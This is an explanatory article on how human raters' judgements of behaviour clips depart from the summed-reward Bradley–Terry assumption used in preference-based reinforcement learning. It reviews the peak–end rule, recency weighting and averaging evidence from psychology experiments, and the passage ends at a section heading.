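# Peak-end, recency and myopic effects when people judge clips of behaviour for reward learning

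## How rewards are learned from compared clips, and the assumption that raters add up

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a simulated robot or a game-playing program, on a task for which nobody can write a good numerical score. People watch pairs of short clips of the agent and choose the better clip in each pair. A program fits a reward function to their choices, and the agent learns to maximize that reward.

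Inferring rewards from people's choices between clips requires a theory of how people choose. Most work in the field assumes that a person adds up the value of every moment in each clip and tends to pick the clip with the larger total. Research on how people look back on experiences gives some reason to doubt this. *PREFAB* (2026), a paper on labelling emotions, summarises the peak–end rule, according to which people judge a past episode largely by its most intense point and its end rather than by its overall average. If raters judge clips of behaviour that way, a program built on the assumption that they add up values will misinterpret their choices.

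### The procedure

At each time step, the agent is in a *state* (for a robot, say, the angles and speeds of its joints) and takes an *action* (the torques it applies). A *reward* r(s, a) is a number for how good it is to take action a in state s. A *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to make the total reward as large as possible. A *clip*, which most papers call a segment, is a run of H consecutive states and actions. The *rater*, or "teacher" in many papers, is whoever compares the clips.

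Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, took an idea that others had tried on smaller problems and scaled it up to deep neural networks, Atari games and simulated robots. Their procedure is a loop:

1. The agent acts under its current policy and leaves a record of states and actions.
2. The system cuts pairs of clips out of that record. It selects pairs on which several separately trained reward models disagree, since an answer there should be the most informative.
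3. A rater watches both clips and marks one as better, or both as equally good, or the pair as impossible to compare. The system throws the incomparable pairs away.
4. The system fits a reward function r̂, itself a neural network, to all the comparisons so far.
5. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to maximise the sum of r̂. The agent's behaviour changes, and new clips come out of it.

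The steps run at the same time, so the rater keeps comparing clips while the agent learns. When Christiano and colleagues instead collected comparisons only at the start of training, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without learning to score any, and played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events.

The clips were one to two seconds long, and the hired raters took three to five seconds to judge a typical pair. With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched reinforcement learning on the true reward across the simulated robotics tasks. With 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, a one-legged robot learned to do backflips, for which no reward function existed.

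Christiano and colleagues had raters compare clips rather than single frames. They found that longer clips taught the reward model more per comparison, though less per frame, and that raters needed a while just to understand what was happening in a very short clip. They settled on roughly the shortest length at which viewing time grew in line with clip length. Unlike a rater comparing single frames, a rater comparing clips has to combine many moments into one verdict, and the system records only that verdict.

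### The Bradley–Terry model

To fit r̂, the system needs a formula that turns rewards into a predicted choice. Christiano and colleagues took theirs from Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published a model of paired comparisons in 1952. Write R̂(σ) for the sum of r̂ over all the steps of a clip σ, a quantity known as the clip's *partial return*. The predicted chance that a rater prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is

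P̂(σ¹ ≻ σ²) = exp R̂(σ¹) / [exp R̂(σ¹) + exp R̂(σ²)]

Dividing top and bottom by exp R̂(σ¹) gives

P̂(σ¹ ≻ σ²) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[R̂(σ¹) − R̂(σ²)]))

which is the logistic function of the difference between the two totals. Equal totals give 0.5, a lead of 2 gives about 0.88, and a lead of 5 gives about 0.99. Elo ratings in chess work in the same way, with a gap in points standing for a chance of winning. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, on the grounds that people slip now and then however obvious the answer. The prediction then becomes 0.9 P̂ + 0.05, so no lead, however large, takes it above 0.95.

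Fitting means choosing r̂ to make the observed answers as likely as possible, or equivalently to minimise the cross-entropy loss

loss(r̂) = −Σ [μ(1) log P̂(σ¹ ≻ σ²) + μ(2) log P̂(σ² ≻ σ¹)]

where the sum runs over all recorded comparisons. The pair μ is (1, 0) if the rater chose clip 1, (0, 1) if the rater chose clip 2, and (½, ½) for a tie. Suppose the current r̂ gives clip 1 a chance of 0.88. If the rater picks clip 1, that comparison adds about 0.13 to the loss. If the rater picks clip 2, it adds about 2.13, and the next adjustment of r̂ will be correspondingly larger.

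The derivative of the loss with respect to r̂ at any step of the chosen clip is −(1 − P̂), where P̂ is the predicted probability of the rater's actual choice. This doesn't depend on when the step occurs, so training pushes r̂ up equally at every step of the chosen clip and down equally at every step of the rejected clip, whichever moment swayed the rater. The network can learn which moments deserve the credit only from the pattern across many comparisons, where similar states appear alongside better and worse ones.

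The formula is still in use. *PrefO2O* (2026) fits rewards with the same summed score and loss. *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) adopts a different score, but notes that most of the literature assumes the formula, including well-known work on training language models from human feedback. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) attributes the formula's continuing appeal to its simplicity and the amount of research already built on it.

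### What adding up would require of a rater

The summed-reward assumption is that raters choose between clips as if they had scored each step and added the scores, with some noise in the final choice. It does not require raters to do sums in their heads, since they see a video and no numbers. In *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, Bewley and Lecue (2022) explain that the assumption treats the person as assessing each state and action independently and then taking an accurate, unweighted sum over the whole clip.

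If each step is assessed independently, a moment is worth the same whatever came before it. Such a reward is called *Markovian*. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) includes small tasks that break this condition. In one, reaching a treasure is worth something only if the agent has first fetched a key, but the recorded state contains only the agent's position. A person who watched the whole clip would know whether the agent had fetched the key, but a reward function of position alone cannot take this into account.

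An unweighted sum also gives the reward at every step equal weight, whether the step comes first or last and whether it belongs to a dull stretch or a crash. Christiano and colleagues note in a footnote that their formula could be read as modelling a person who is indifferent to when things happen, and that explicit discounting, or inferring the person's own discounting, would also have been reasonable. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, object to equal weights, arguing that people are highly sensitive to remarkable moments.

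The Bradley–Terry model allows for only one kind of mistake, in which the rater totals the reward in each clip correctly but picks the clip with the smaller total. These mistakes become rarer as the gap between the totals widens, and when the totals are equal, the rater is equally likely to pick either clip. But a rater who has half forgotten the start of each clip leans towards the same sort of clip every time, so collecting more comparisons will not average the error away.

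Bewley and Lecue acknowledge that the case for assuming raters add up rewards rests on "simplicity and mathematical convenience" and that the assumption lacks well-evidenced psychological support. It is convenient because reinforcement learning algorithms maximise a sum of per-step rewards, so they can use a reward function fitted to sums without modification.

### Other ways to score a clip

The logistic formula can use any score in place of the partial return, so each competing theory of how raters judge clips can be written as a different score. Let r_1, …, r_H be the rewards at steps 1 to H of a clip.

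A rater who follows the peak–end rule in its simplest form uses

½ (r_peak + r_H)

where r_peak is the reward at the most intense step, good or bad. Neither the length of the clip nor anything else in it makes any difference.

A rater with recency weighting uses

Σ γ^(H−t) r_t

with γ between 0 and 1. The last step has weight 1, the one before it γ, the one before that γ², and so on back to the start. This score comes from Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, a benchmark that tests learning algorithms on simulated raters with various human failings. One of these is the "myopic" rater, with γ = 0.9, whom Lee and colleagues justify by suggesting that a person may remember and focus more on the end of the clip. (How algorithms fare with this rater is a separate matter.) The same simulated rater is still in service: *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts it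 to test robustness to imperfect feedback.

A forward-discounting rater uses

Σ γ^(t−1) r_t

so the *first* step has weight 1 and the weights shrink towards the end. This is the usual way of discounting in reinforcement learning, where a reward counts for less the longer the agent has to wait for it. It too goes by the name "myopic". *Human irrationality* (2021) uses the word for people who consider only near-term rewards, and models them by lowering γ or by cutting off their planning after a few steps. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, write out the forward-discounted sum for clips and call the case γ = 0 "fully myopic".

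"Myopic" therefore describes two opposite habits, and the difference is easiest to see at γ = 0, where the forward-discounting rater judges a clip only by its first step and the recency-weighting rater judges it only by its last. Forward discounting is impatience about later steps, while recency weighting is closer to forgetting earlier ones. Evidence for one is not evidence for the other, so a paper's results for "myopic" raters are hard to interpret without checking the exponent on γ.

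Neither formula is likely to describe people exactly. Knox and colleagues point out that people do not typically discount the future exponentially, and the geometric weights in B-Pref are a modelling choice too. The effect of these weights also depends heavily on clip length. With γ = 0.9, the first step of a five-step clip has 66% of the weight of the last step. In a fifty-step clip it has about 0.6%, and the final ten steps have roughly two thirds of the total weight.

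### One pair of clips, scored every way

Two example clips have five steps each. Clip A is steady, with rewards 3, 3, 3, 3, 3. Clip B starts with no reward, peaks at the third step and ends fairly well, with rewards 0, 0, 8, 1, 4. The last column below shows the result of applying the logistic formula to each pair of scores.

| Score | Clip A | Clip B | Likelier choice | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
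| Sum (partial return) | 15 | 13 | A | 0.88 |
| Average per step | 3 | 2.6 | A | 0.60 |
| Peak–end average | 3 | 6 | B | 0.05 |
| Recency-weighted, γ = 0.9 | 12.3 | 11.4 | A | 0.71 |
| Recency-weighted, γ = 0.5 | 5.8 | 6.5 | B | 0.33 |
| Forward-discounted, γ = 0.9 | 12.3 | 9.8 | A | 0.92 |
| Forward-discounted, γ = 0.5 | 5.8 | 2.4 | A | 0.97 |

The peak–end rater prefers B, and does so more confidently than the adding rater prefers A. Recency weighting favours B only when it is strong, with γ below about 0.77, so a rater with B-Pref's setting of 0.9 would still lean towards A on clips this short. Forward discounting never favours B here, because B's good moments come late. The exact probabilities depend on the scale of the rewards, so they matter less than the order.

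Psychologists often contrast the peak–end rule with the average of the moments. Reward learning normally compares clips of equal length, for which the average is the sum divided by the length H, so the average and the sum always rank a pair the same way. A finding that people judge such clips by the average would therefore support the summed-reward assumption, even though the average and the sum can rank clips differently when their lengths differ.

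Raters might judge a clip in three ways. First, they might go by its peak and its end; recency weighting is a related account that keeps only the emphasis on the end. Second, they might go by roughly the average of all the moments. Third, they might look beyond the rewards inside the clip to where it leads. In an example from Assmus and colleagues, one agent moves towards a goal and another moves away from it, at the same average distance. An evaluator would prefer the first, but the partial return may not reflect the difference. Their score therefore adds an estimate of what will follow the final step to the forward-discounted sum, while Knox and colleagues use regret, the shortfall from the best behaviour available.

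The third account's prediction for A and B depends on what their final states are worth, which the figures don't include. If a rater simply adds that worth to the sum, they will prefer B whenever its final state is worth over 2 points more than A's. A rater who picks B might therefore be following the peak–end rule, weighting recent steps heavily, or sensibly looking ahead to what the agent will do next. Distinguishing these explanations requires pairs of clips for which they predict different choices.

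## The view that people judge an episode by its peak and its end

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Barbara Fredrickson and the physician Donald Redelmeier did the early experiments behind the peak–end rule, most of them in the 1990s. They studied pain and pleasure that people had felt themselves, rather than judgements of robot clips. But one of their experiments used a pair of episodes that can show whether someone judges an episode by adding up its moments.

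Kahneman calls the sum of momentary experience over an episode its *total utility*, and the value a person gives the episode afterwards its *remembered utility*. Under the summed-reward assumption, the two agree. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, doubted this and compared two metaphors for memory. If memory works like a film, a person can replay an episode and weight each part by how long it lasted. If memory is more like a collection of snapshots, it contains no direct record of time, and people are more likely to average the snapshots than to add them.

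Much of the theory depends on how averages behave. The weights in an average must add up to one however long the episode is, so each new moment takes weight away from the others, whereas in a sum it would only add to the total. Adding a mildly painful minute to the end of a very painful episode can therefore make people judge the whole episode less harshly. Fredrickson and Kahneman favoured an extreme version, in which a few moments get a lot of weight and most get none. Under the peak–end rule, those few are the peak and the end.

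*The Peak–End Rule and Retrospective Emotional Valence in Digital Learning Tasks*, a study of a word-learning app, splits the rule into two principles: people judge an episode mainly by its peak and end, and they neglect its duration. The evidence for duration neglect is better, but people would also neglect duration if they averaged every moment equally, without giving the peak or end extra weight.

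### Ninety seconds of cold water preferred to sixty

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) had 32 male students put a hand in cold water twice. In the short trial, the student kept one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. The long trial, with the other hand, began the same way but continued for another 30 seconds while a hidden pump warmed the water by about one degree. Students used a dial to report their discomfort from 0 to 14 throughout each trial. The order of the trials and the hand used for each varied between students, who weren't told that the trials would differ. They expected a third trial, and the experimenter let them choose which of the first two to repeat.

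Twenty-two of the 32 (69%) chose the long one.

To see why this conflicts with adding up, write d_t for the discomfort at second t. The totals are

short trial: d_1 + … + d_60

long trial: d_1 + … + d_60 + (d_61 + … + d_90)

The first 60 seconds felt almost the same in both trials, with average readings at 60 seconds of 8.44 in the short trial and 8.34 in the long one. The difference between the totals is therefore the bracket, which is positive if the last 30 seconds hurt at all. They still hurt, with the average reading falling by 2.65 points to about 5.7. Forward discounting can shrink the bracket but can't make it negative. Kahneman and colleagues point out that if the students had been minimising their pain, none of them would have chosen the long trial. Someone who adds up the pain and chooses with the random noise of the Bradley–Terry model would sometimes choose the long trial, but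 less than half the time.

The students were breaking a rule that Kahneman and colleagues call *temporal monotonicity*: adding painful moments to the end of an episode can only make it worse. (Whether breaking it is a mistake is a separate question.)

The peak–end rule predicts the students' choice. If we simplify by assuming that discomfort stays at 8.4 for the first minute and then falls in a straight line to 5.7, the average of peak and end is 8.4 for the short trial and about 7.1 for the long one. B-Pref's recency weighting, with γ = 0.9 per second, also predicts the choice. It gives the short trial a discomfort score of about 84 and the long trial about 65, because the worst pain is further in the past when the long trial ends. The plain average falls too, but only from 8.4 to about 8.0, and it might not fall at all if the real pain took a while to build up. So the cold-water result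 is evidence against unweighted and forward-discounted sums, but it doesn't single out the peak–end rule from the other alternatives to them.

Differences between the students fit the idea that the ending mattered. Of the 21 whose discomfort dropped by at least two points in the last half-minute, 17 chose the long trial. Of the other 11, who felt little or no relief, five chose the long trial and six the short one.

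Afterwards, the students reported on average that the long trial had caused less discomfort overall and had been less cold at its worst, though it contained everything in the short trial and more. Yet they were right on average about which trial had lasted longer. One student, having just compared the durations, muttered, "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense." The students' choices correlated at 0.80 with their comparison of overall discomfort but only 0.16 with their comparison of durations.

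Kahneman and colleagues worried that reporting discomfort continuously might have made the worst and last moments stand out, so they repeated the experiment without the dial. This time, 24 of 37 participants chose the long trial. If people chose by coin toss, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in ten, so the second experiment would not be convincing alone. The combined result, 46 of 69, is much harder to attribute to chance. Still, 69 people is a small sample for such a famous result, and the first group were all male students at one university.

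### Film clips rated from moment to moment

To find out which moments count, Fredrickson and Kahneman recorded both how people felt throughout an episode and how they judged it afterwards. Thirty-two students watched clips with little or no plot, six pleasant (such as a puppy playing with a flower and penguins diving off a glacier) and six unpleasant (such as an amputation and the aftermath of Hiroshima). Each clip had a long version, lasting between one and about two minutes, and a short version made from roughly the first third of the long one. Each student saw only one version of each clip. While watching, the students moved a slider to show how good or bad they felt, and a computer recorded its position every second. After each clip, they marked on a line how much pleasure or displeasure it had given them overall.

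For each viewer, Fredrickson and Kahneman then correlated the overall verdicts with the most extreme slider reading (the peak), the average reading over the last ten seconds (the end) and the length of the clip. The table gives the average correlations across viewers. The last three rows show how much influence each factor has when the others are held constant.

| Predictor of the overall verdict | Pleasant clips | Unpleasant clips |
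|---|---|---|
| Peak | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| End | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Peak and end added together | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Duration | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Peak, holding the end constant | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| End, holding the peak constant | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Duration, holding peak plus end constant | 0.06 | −0.02 |

Duration did have some effect on ratings of the unpleasant clips. On a scale of 0 to 100, viewers gave the long versions an average displeasure of 65 and the short versions 55. But the slider readings show that viewers also felt worse as these clips went on, and once Fredrickson and Kahneman allowed for the peak and the end, duration made no further difference. Viewers did notice the difference in length, though they underestimated it. They judged the long versions to be about twice as long as the short ones, when they were about three times as long.

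The evidence for the end is weaker here than the rule's fame suggests. With the unpleasant clips, knowing how a viewer felt at the end added almost nothing to knowing the peak. This may be because feelings got steadily worse, so the worst moment tended to come late, and the correlation between peak and end was 0.91. Fredrickson and Kahneman also tried the average feeling over the whole clip, but it added no new information. They reasonably kept the peak and the end because two moments make a simpler summary, but the experiment doesn't show that those moments predict viewers' judgements better than the average does.

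Fredrickson and Kahneman also pointed to two pleasant clips whose long versions got lower marks than the short ones. For waves breaking on a beach, the short version averaged 51 and the long one 45, although feelings stayed positive to the end. This would be a breach of monotonicity like the one in the cold-water study, but only sixteen students saw each version and their marks varied widely, so the six-point gap could easily be due to chance. They urged caution about the partial correlations, which rest on six clips per viewer. They put more trust in the overall pattern, in which duration had a small and inconsistent effect for pleasant clips and, for unpleasant ones, influenced verdicts less than it influenced momentary feelings.

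Their second study comes closer to the rater's job. Ninety-six other students watched the same clips and then ranked them for use in a future videotape, choosing the ones that would be most pleasant, or least unpleasant, for most people. Half of them knew about the ranking before they watched, as raters in reward learning always do. For unpleasant clips, duration correlated with the rankings at 0.24 among those who knew and 0.12 among those who didn't. The difference was only marginally significant, but it is consistent with people keeping better track as they watch when they know they will have to judge.

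### Colonoscopy patients

In *Patients' Memories of Painful Medical Treatments*, Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) tested the same idea on patients in real pain. They followed 154 people having a colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a flexible camera, and 133 having lithotripsy, which breaks up kidney stones with shock waves. The patients reported their pain as it happened and later judged the total pain of the procedure. Their judgements correlated with the worst pain and the pain in the last three minutes. Patients did not remember long procedures as especially bad, even though being asked for the total gave them a reason to take duration into account. An early report on the colonoscopy patients gives durations ranging from 4 to 69 minutes.

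A correlation of this sort can't establish that the ending shapes the memory, because a patient in severe pain throughout will also have a high peak and a painful end. Testing this requires changing the ending and leaving the rest alone, as Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) did in *Memories of colonoscopy*, a randomized trial with 682 patients. For half of them, the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it, which is uncomfortable but hurts less than what comes before. The staff opened the envelope with the patient's assignment only after fully inserting the instrument, so they couldn't treat the two groups differently before then.

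Pain in the last three minutes averaged 1.7 out of 10 in the extended group and 2.5 in the other group. The extended group then rated the whole procedure as less unpleasant (4.4 against 4.9) and ranked it lower in a list of unpleasant experiences that included a dental visit and two days in bed with flu. Because the groups were randomly assigned, this is the best evidence that a gentler ending improves the memory of an episode, though the effect is only about a fifth of a standard deviation.

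The trial is weaker evidence that people prefer more pain to less, because the extended group doesn't appear to have suffered more overall. On average, the extended procedures lasted less than a minute longer than the ordinary ones. Multiplying average pain by average duration gives a rough total of 97 for the extended group and 99 for the other.

Some of the trial's results also fit the peak–end rule poorly. Across all the patients, retrospective ratings of the procedure correlated at 0.56 with average pain, 0.44 with peak pain, 0.40 with pain in the middle, 0.33 with final pain, 0.32 with initial pain and 0.10 with duration. Final pain therefore predicted the ratings no better than initial or middle pain did. The patients certainly neglected duration, but they don't seem to have relied only on the peak and the end.

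Better memories may also have changed what patients did, but this is less certain. Over about the next five years, 53% of the extended group and 48% of the other group returned for another colonoscopy, a difference that chance could explain. After Redelmeier and colleagues adjusted for earlier colonoscopies, the reason for the procedure and any abnormal findings, the odds of returning were 41% higher in the extended group, with a confidence interval of 2% to 96%.

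Similar results exist for effort. *Mental effort and discomfort*, a study of a demanding cognitive task, reports that the average, peak and end each helped predict how much effort and discomfort people remembered, while the real-time total did not. Shadmehr (2013) describes an experiment in which people preferred producing forces that took longer and tailed off slowly to producing forces that ended quickly. But the longer forces also changed more gradually throughout, so people may have liked the smoothness rather than the ending.

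### Judging someone else's experience

Reward-learning raters watch something happen to a machine, so two results about onlookers from the same research programme are more directly relevant to them than findings about patients who remember pain.

In the colonoscopy study, the doctor and nurse also judged each patient's overall discomfort, without seeing the patient's own ratings. Kahneman and colleagues report that these judgements, like the patients', followed the worst and final moments and were unrelated to how long the procedure took.

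The second is an experiment that Carol Varey and Kahneman published in 1992. Participants read a series of discomfort ratings, from 0 to 10, which another person had supposedly given every five minutes during something unpleasant, such as exposure to loud drilling. They then judged how bad the whole episode had been. They judged the series 2–5–8–4 to be much less bad than 2–5–8, although it is the same episode with five more minutes of discomfort at the end. In Kahneman and Fredrickson's later reanalysis, the peak and the final rating, equally weighted, accounted for 94% of the variation in judgements, and adding duration explained only another 3%.

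| Score | 2–5–8 | 2–5–8–4 | Judged worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 15 | 19 | 2–5–8–4 |
| Average | 5 | 4.75 | 2–5–8, narrowly |
| Peak–end average | 8 | 6 | 2–5–8 |

The average ranks the two series correctly, but it predicts a tiny gap between them, and participants saw a large one. This is the classic result that most clearly favours the peak–end rule over the plain average. However, a list of numbers is a poor substitute for a video, and it makes the highest and last values unusually easy to pick out.

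### Why peaks and endings might dominate

Kahneman and colleagues treat this pattern as one case of a broader habit of judging things that extend over time by a few selected moments. They compare it with vision, which seems to represent an object by its boundaries and singular points rather than by every patch of its surface. On this account, people still know how long an episode lasted, but they neglect its duration because they don't attend to it when they ask themselves how bad the episode was.

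The cold-water results support the claim about attention, since most of the students could say which trial was longer but didn't use that knowledge when choosing. Fredrickson and Kahneman also predicted that explicitly directing people's attention to time should reduce the neglect, but neither of their film studies tested this. The evidence for the claim about snapshots is weaker, because a person who remembers a single overall impression of an episode's intensity would also neglect duration.

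Another explanation appeals to limited memory. *Retrospective Evaluation of Sequential Events and the Influence of Preference-Dependent Working Memory*, a computational study, assumes that integrating pleasure across every moment of an experience is not normally feasible, so the brain has to approximate. This sounds more plausible for a holiday than for a short clip, because keeping a running total only requires remembering one number and updating it as each moment passes. The peak–end rule requires two, the most extreme moment so far and the current one. Limited memory can explain why people who reconstruct an episode afterwards rely on fragments, but it can't by itself explain why people who know they will have to judge the episode don't keep a running total. It is also hard to reconcile with Varey and Kahneman's experiment, where the ratings were a handful of written numbers and participants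 still gave duration little weight.

Endings may also matter because they tell people how things turned out. In her doctoral research, Fredrickson had pairs of strangers talk for several hours. Some participants believed that the relationship would end that day and others that it would continue. In the first group, people's feelings during the last conversation closely matched their overall judgement of the relationship. In the second group there was no such match, although the conversation was just as recent. Ziv Carmon and Kahneman found a related effect in simulated queues. People who had enjoyed hoping for a short wait, and then lost hope, judged the whole wait by their disappointment.

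If endings work this way, the last moment has to feel like a conclusion, not just come last. Many clips for reward learning stop partway through an action, before the outcome is clear. Fredrickson's result gives some reason to expect a weaker end effect in these clips than in ones that finish with the robot on its feet or on the floor.

The newest explanation comes from machine learning. Veselý, Todorov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trace-Mediated Peak Bias* that a preference for peaks can arise from the way a learner assigns credit for rewards. A reinforcement learning agent estimates the value of each state, which is the discounted reward it can expect from then on. When a reward is larger or smaller than the estimate implied, the agent corrects its estimates, and an *eligibility trace* determines how far back the correction reaches. A parameter λ sets the length of the trace, from 0,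 where the agent corrects only the most recent state's value, to 1, where the correction reaches back to the start of the episode.

Veselý and colleagues trained a small neural network on two paths of ten steps. One gave a reward of 2 at every step. The other gave 10 at the third step, 6 at the last and nothing at the other steps. With their discount factor of 0.95, the steady path is worth about 16.1 and the peaked path about 12.8, but for values of λ between about 0.15 and 0.5, the network ranked the peaked path higher. They attribute this to the large corrections that large rewards produce, which overwhelm the many small corrections from the steady path because all of them act on the same weights. When they switched to RMSprop, a training method that scales down unusually large corrections, the bias disappeared. They conclude that the human peak–end rule may likewise reflect a brain that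 learns without this kind of scaling.

The support for that conclusion is weak. It comes from one simulated task with no human data, and the simulation produces at most half of the rule. In Veselý and colleagues' training formula, the error at each step counts λ times as much as the error at the step before. With λ = 0.3, the tenth step has about one fifty-thousandth of the weight of the first, so the reward at the end can hardly explain the result. A peak at the third step also gets more weight than a later one would, simply because it comes early. Moving the peak to the eighth step would help show whether the network gives more weight to large rewards or merely to early ones, but Veselý and colleagues report only the one arrangement.

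## The view that the average of the moments predicts judgements as well

The classic experiments show that people give an episode's length little weight when they judge it afterwards, but show less clearly what people use instead. *All's Well That Ends (and Peaks) Well*, a 2022 meta-analysis of 174 effect sizes, reports a correlation of 0.58 between peak–end scores and overall judgements, but also reports that the plain average of the moments predicts those judgements about as well. Which rule people use matters for reward learning, because a rater who goes by the average will rank two equally long clips as the summed-reward assumption predicts.

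### Why a good fit for the peak and the end proves little

Most of the evidence consists of correlations between people's overall judgements and the peak, the end or the average of what they felt, but these three measures tend to rise and fall together.

Take five made-up episodes of equal length, with discomfort scored at five moments in each.

| Episode | Discomfort | Average | Peak–end average |
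|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1, 3, 1, 1 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 2, 6, 2 | 2.6 | 4 |
| 3 | 5, 5, 4, 4, 3 | 4.2 | 4 |
| 4 | 3, 4, 8, 6, 6 | 5.4 | 7 |
| 5 | 7, 8, 7, 7, 5 | 6.8 | 6.5 |

If someone judges each episode by its plain average, their judgements will still correlate at 0.91 with the peak–end scores, so a researcher who tested only the peak–end rule would think it had passed easily. The two accounts disagree only about particular pairs of episodes. Episodes 2 and 3 have the same peak–end score, but episode 3 has a much higher average. The accounts also rank episodes 4 and 5 in opposite orders.

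The overlap is about as large in real data. In *How we remember the emotional intensity of past musical experiences*, Schäfer, Zimmermann and Sedlmeier (2014) found a correlation of 0.90 between the average and the peak–end score of the songs their participants rated. They also cite an analysis by Cojuharenco and Ryvkin in which neither measure predicted overall judgements better than the other.

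Newer applied work has the same difficulty. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care*, surveyed 324 patients after a consultation. Patients' trust in the doctor correlated with their experience of the end of the visit (0.86), the process (0.84) and the high points (0.83). Those figures are too close to show that the end matters most. The patients also answered all the questions in one sitting, so a generally contented patient would have given high marks throughout, a problem that Li and colleagues acknowledge.

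### Averaging is not adding

If people judge episodes by the average, they neglect the total duration but not how long each part lasts relative to the rest. Suppose someone spends three hours at work, which they rate 2, and then an hour at dinner, which they rate 6. The average over the four hours is 3. Doubling the length of both parts leaves the average at 3, while the sum doubles from 12 to 24. But with one hour of work and three of dinner, the average would be 5. The peak–end rule ignores relative duration too, and gives a score of 6 in every version because dinner is both the best part and the last.

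The three studies in *End Effects of Rated Life Quality* found a pattern nicknamed the James Dean Effect. People rated a wonderful life that ended abruptly above one with extra, mildly pleasant years. They also rated a terrible life as more desirable if it included extra years that were only moderately bad. Adding up the years would predict the opposite in both cases.

Averaging and the peak–end rule both predict both results. Following thirty years at 9 with five at 6 lowers the average from 9 to 8.6 and the peak–end score from 9 to 7.5. Here and in the cold-water experiment, the direction of the change is therefore evidence against the view that people add up the moments, but only its size could help to decide between averaging and the peak–end rule.

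### Days, songs and a film in virtual reality

The largest contrary study, *Evaluating multiepisode events* (Miron-Shatz, 2009), surveyed 810 people in the United States, 820 in France and 805 in Denmark, who went through the previous day episode by episode and reported how they had felt in each. The average of these feelings, weighted by the length of each episode, was the best predictor of how people judged the day as a whole. The end of the day hardly mattered. People also reported whether the day had included a wonderful or an awful moment. Awful moments affected their judgements, and wonderful ones occasionally did.

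The participants reconstructed the episodes from memory, so the study compares one set of memories with another. Someone who remembered the day fondly might have rated every episode more highly, which would favour the average. A day also rarely has a definite conclusion. Using Miron-Shatz's results to defend the summed-reward assumption requires further caution, because peaks and lows contributed more to comparative judgements than to absolute ones, and reward-learning raters make comparative judgements.

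Schäfer and colleagues had 54 psychology students listen to 11 songs, each three to eight minutes long, that the researchers expected them not to know. While listening, the students moved a slider to show how intense their emotions were, and a computer recorded its position ten times a second. After the last song, the students heard a reminder of about 20 seconds from each song and rated the song's overall emotional intensity. The researchers excluded familiar songs and each student's first song, which left 507 ratings to analyse.

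The average correlated with these ratings at 0.81, the peak–end score at 0.78, the sum at 0.74, and the peak and the end separately at 0.70 each. When Schäfer and colleagues put the average and the peak–end score into one regression, the average had a weight of 0.59 and the peak–end score 0.26. They concluded that listeners keep something like a running average in which outstanding moments and the end get extra weight.

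That reading is reasonable, but the weights make the average's advantage look larger than it is. The reported correlations imply that the average alone accounts for about 65% of the variation in ratings, peak–end alone for 61%, and the two together for 67%, so adding either one to the other explains little more. The average may also be measured more reliably, because it pools thousands of slider readings while the peak is a single reading. The reminders, which Schäfer and colleagues chose to be representative of each song, may also have nudged listeners' ratings towards the song's typical level.

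The result for the sum is clearer. Because the songs varied so much in length, a long song could have a high sum despite a low average, and the correlations imply that the sum had almost no predictive value once the average was known. The listeners were averaging the moments rather than adding them, perhaps with some extra weight on the peak and end.

Schäfer and colleagues describe an earlier study by Rozin and colleagues in which twenty people listened to music excerpts of about 40 seconds. Their overall ratings correlated almost equally with the peak (0.82), the peak and end combined (0.81) and the average (0.80), but the combined score was the best predictor for only three of the twenty. Findings on meals are also mixed. One study that Schäfer and colleagues cite found no special role for the peak or the end, and another found that only the peak predicted enjoyment.

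Music and meals are mostly pleasant. To study an experience that mixed good and bad, Strijbosch, Mitas and colleagues (2019), in *From Experience to Memory*, showed 40 students a virtual-reality film of about 14 minutes. The viewer plays a newly awakened android. Two scientists celebrate their success, one kills the other, and the survivor unplugs the android. Afterwards the students retold the story, rated how they had felt overall from 1 (negative) to 9 (positive), and rated each part of their retelling separately. About a week later they gave another overall rating.

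The table shows how much of the variation in the overall ratings each measure could explain. A dash means the relationship was not statistically significant.

| Measure | Straight after the film | About a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Most positive part | 42% | 24% |
| Last part | – | – |
| Average of most positive and last | – | 29% |
| Part the viewer found most memorable | – | 36% |
| Average of all parts | 29% | 46% |

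When the students rated how good or bad they had felt, the most positive part of the film was the best predictor straight afterwards, and the average was the best a week later. The last part failed to predict the ratings both times, although it showed the viewer's own death. When the students rated how aroused they had felt, the average predicted best straight after the film and was practically level with the peak and the peak–end score a week later.

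With only 40 viewers, some of these gaps may be due to chance. The students also rated each part from memory, after giving their overall verdict, which Strijbosch and colleagues acknowledge is a substantial limitation. Going through the film part by part may have helped the students remember it more evenly, which would favour the average a week later.

It is also unclear which moment the peak–end rule should count as the peak in a mixed episode. The most positive part of the film averaged 7.3 and the most negative 2.4, which are almost equally far from the neutral score of 5. Clips of a robot that makes good progress and then falls over have the same ambiguity.

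### Replies in defence of the peak and the end

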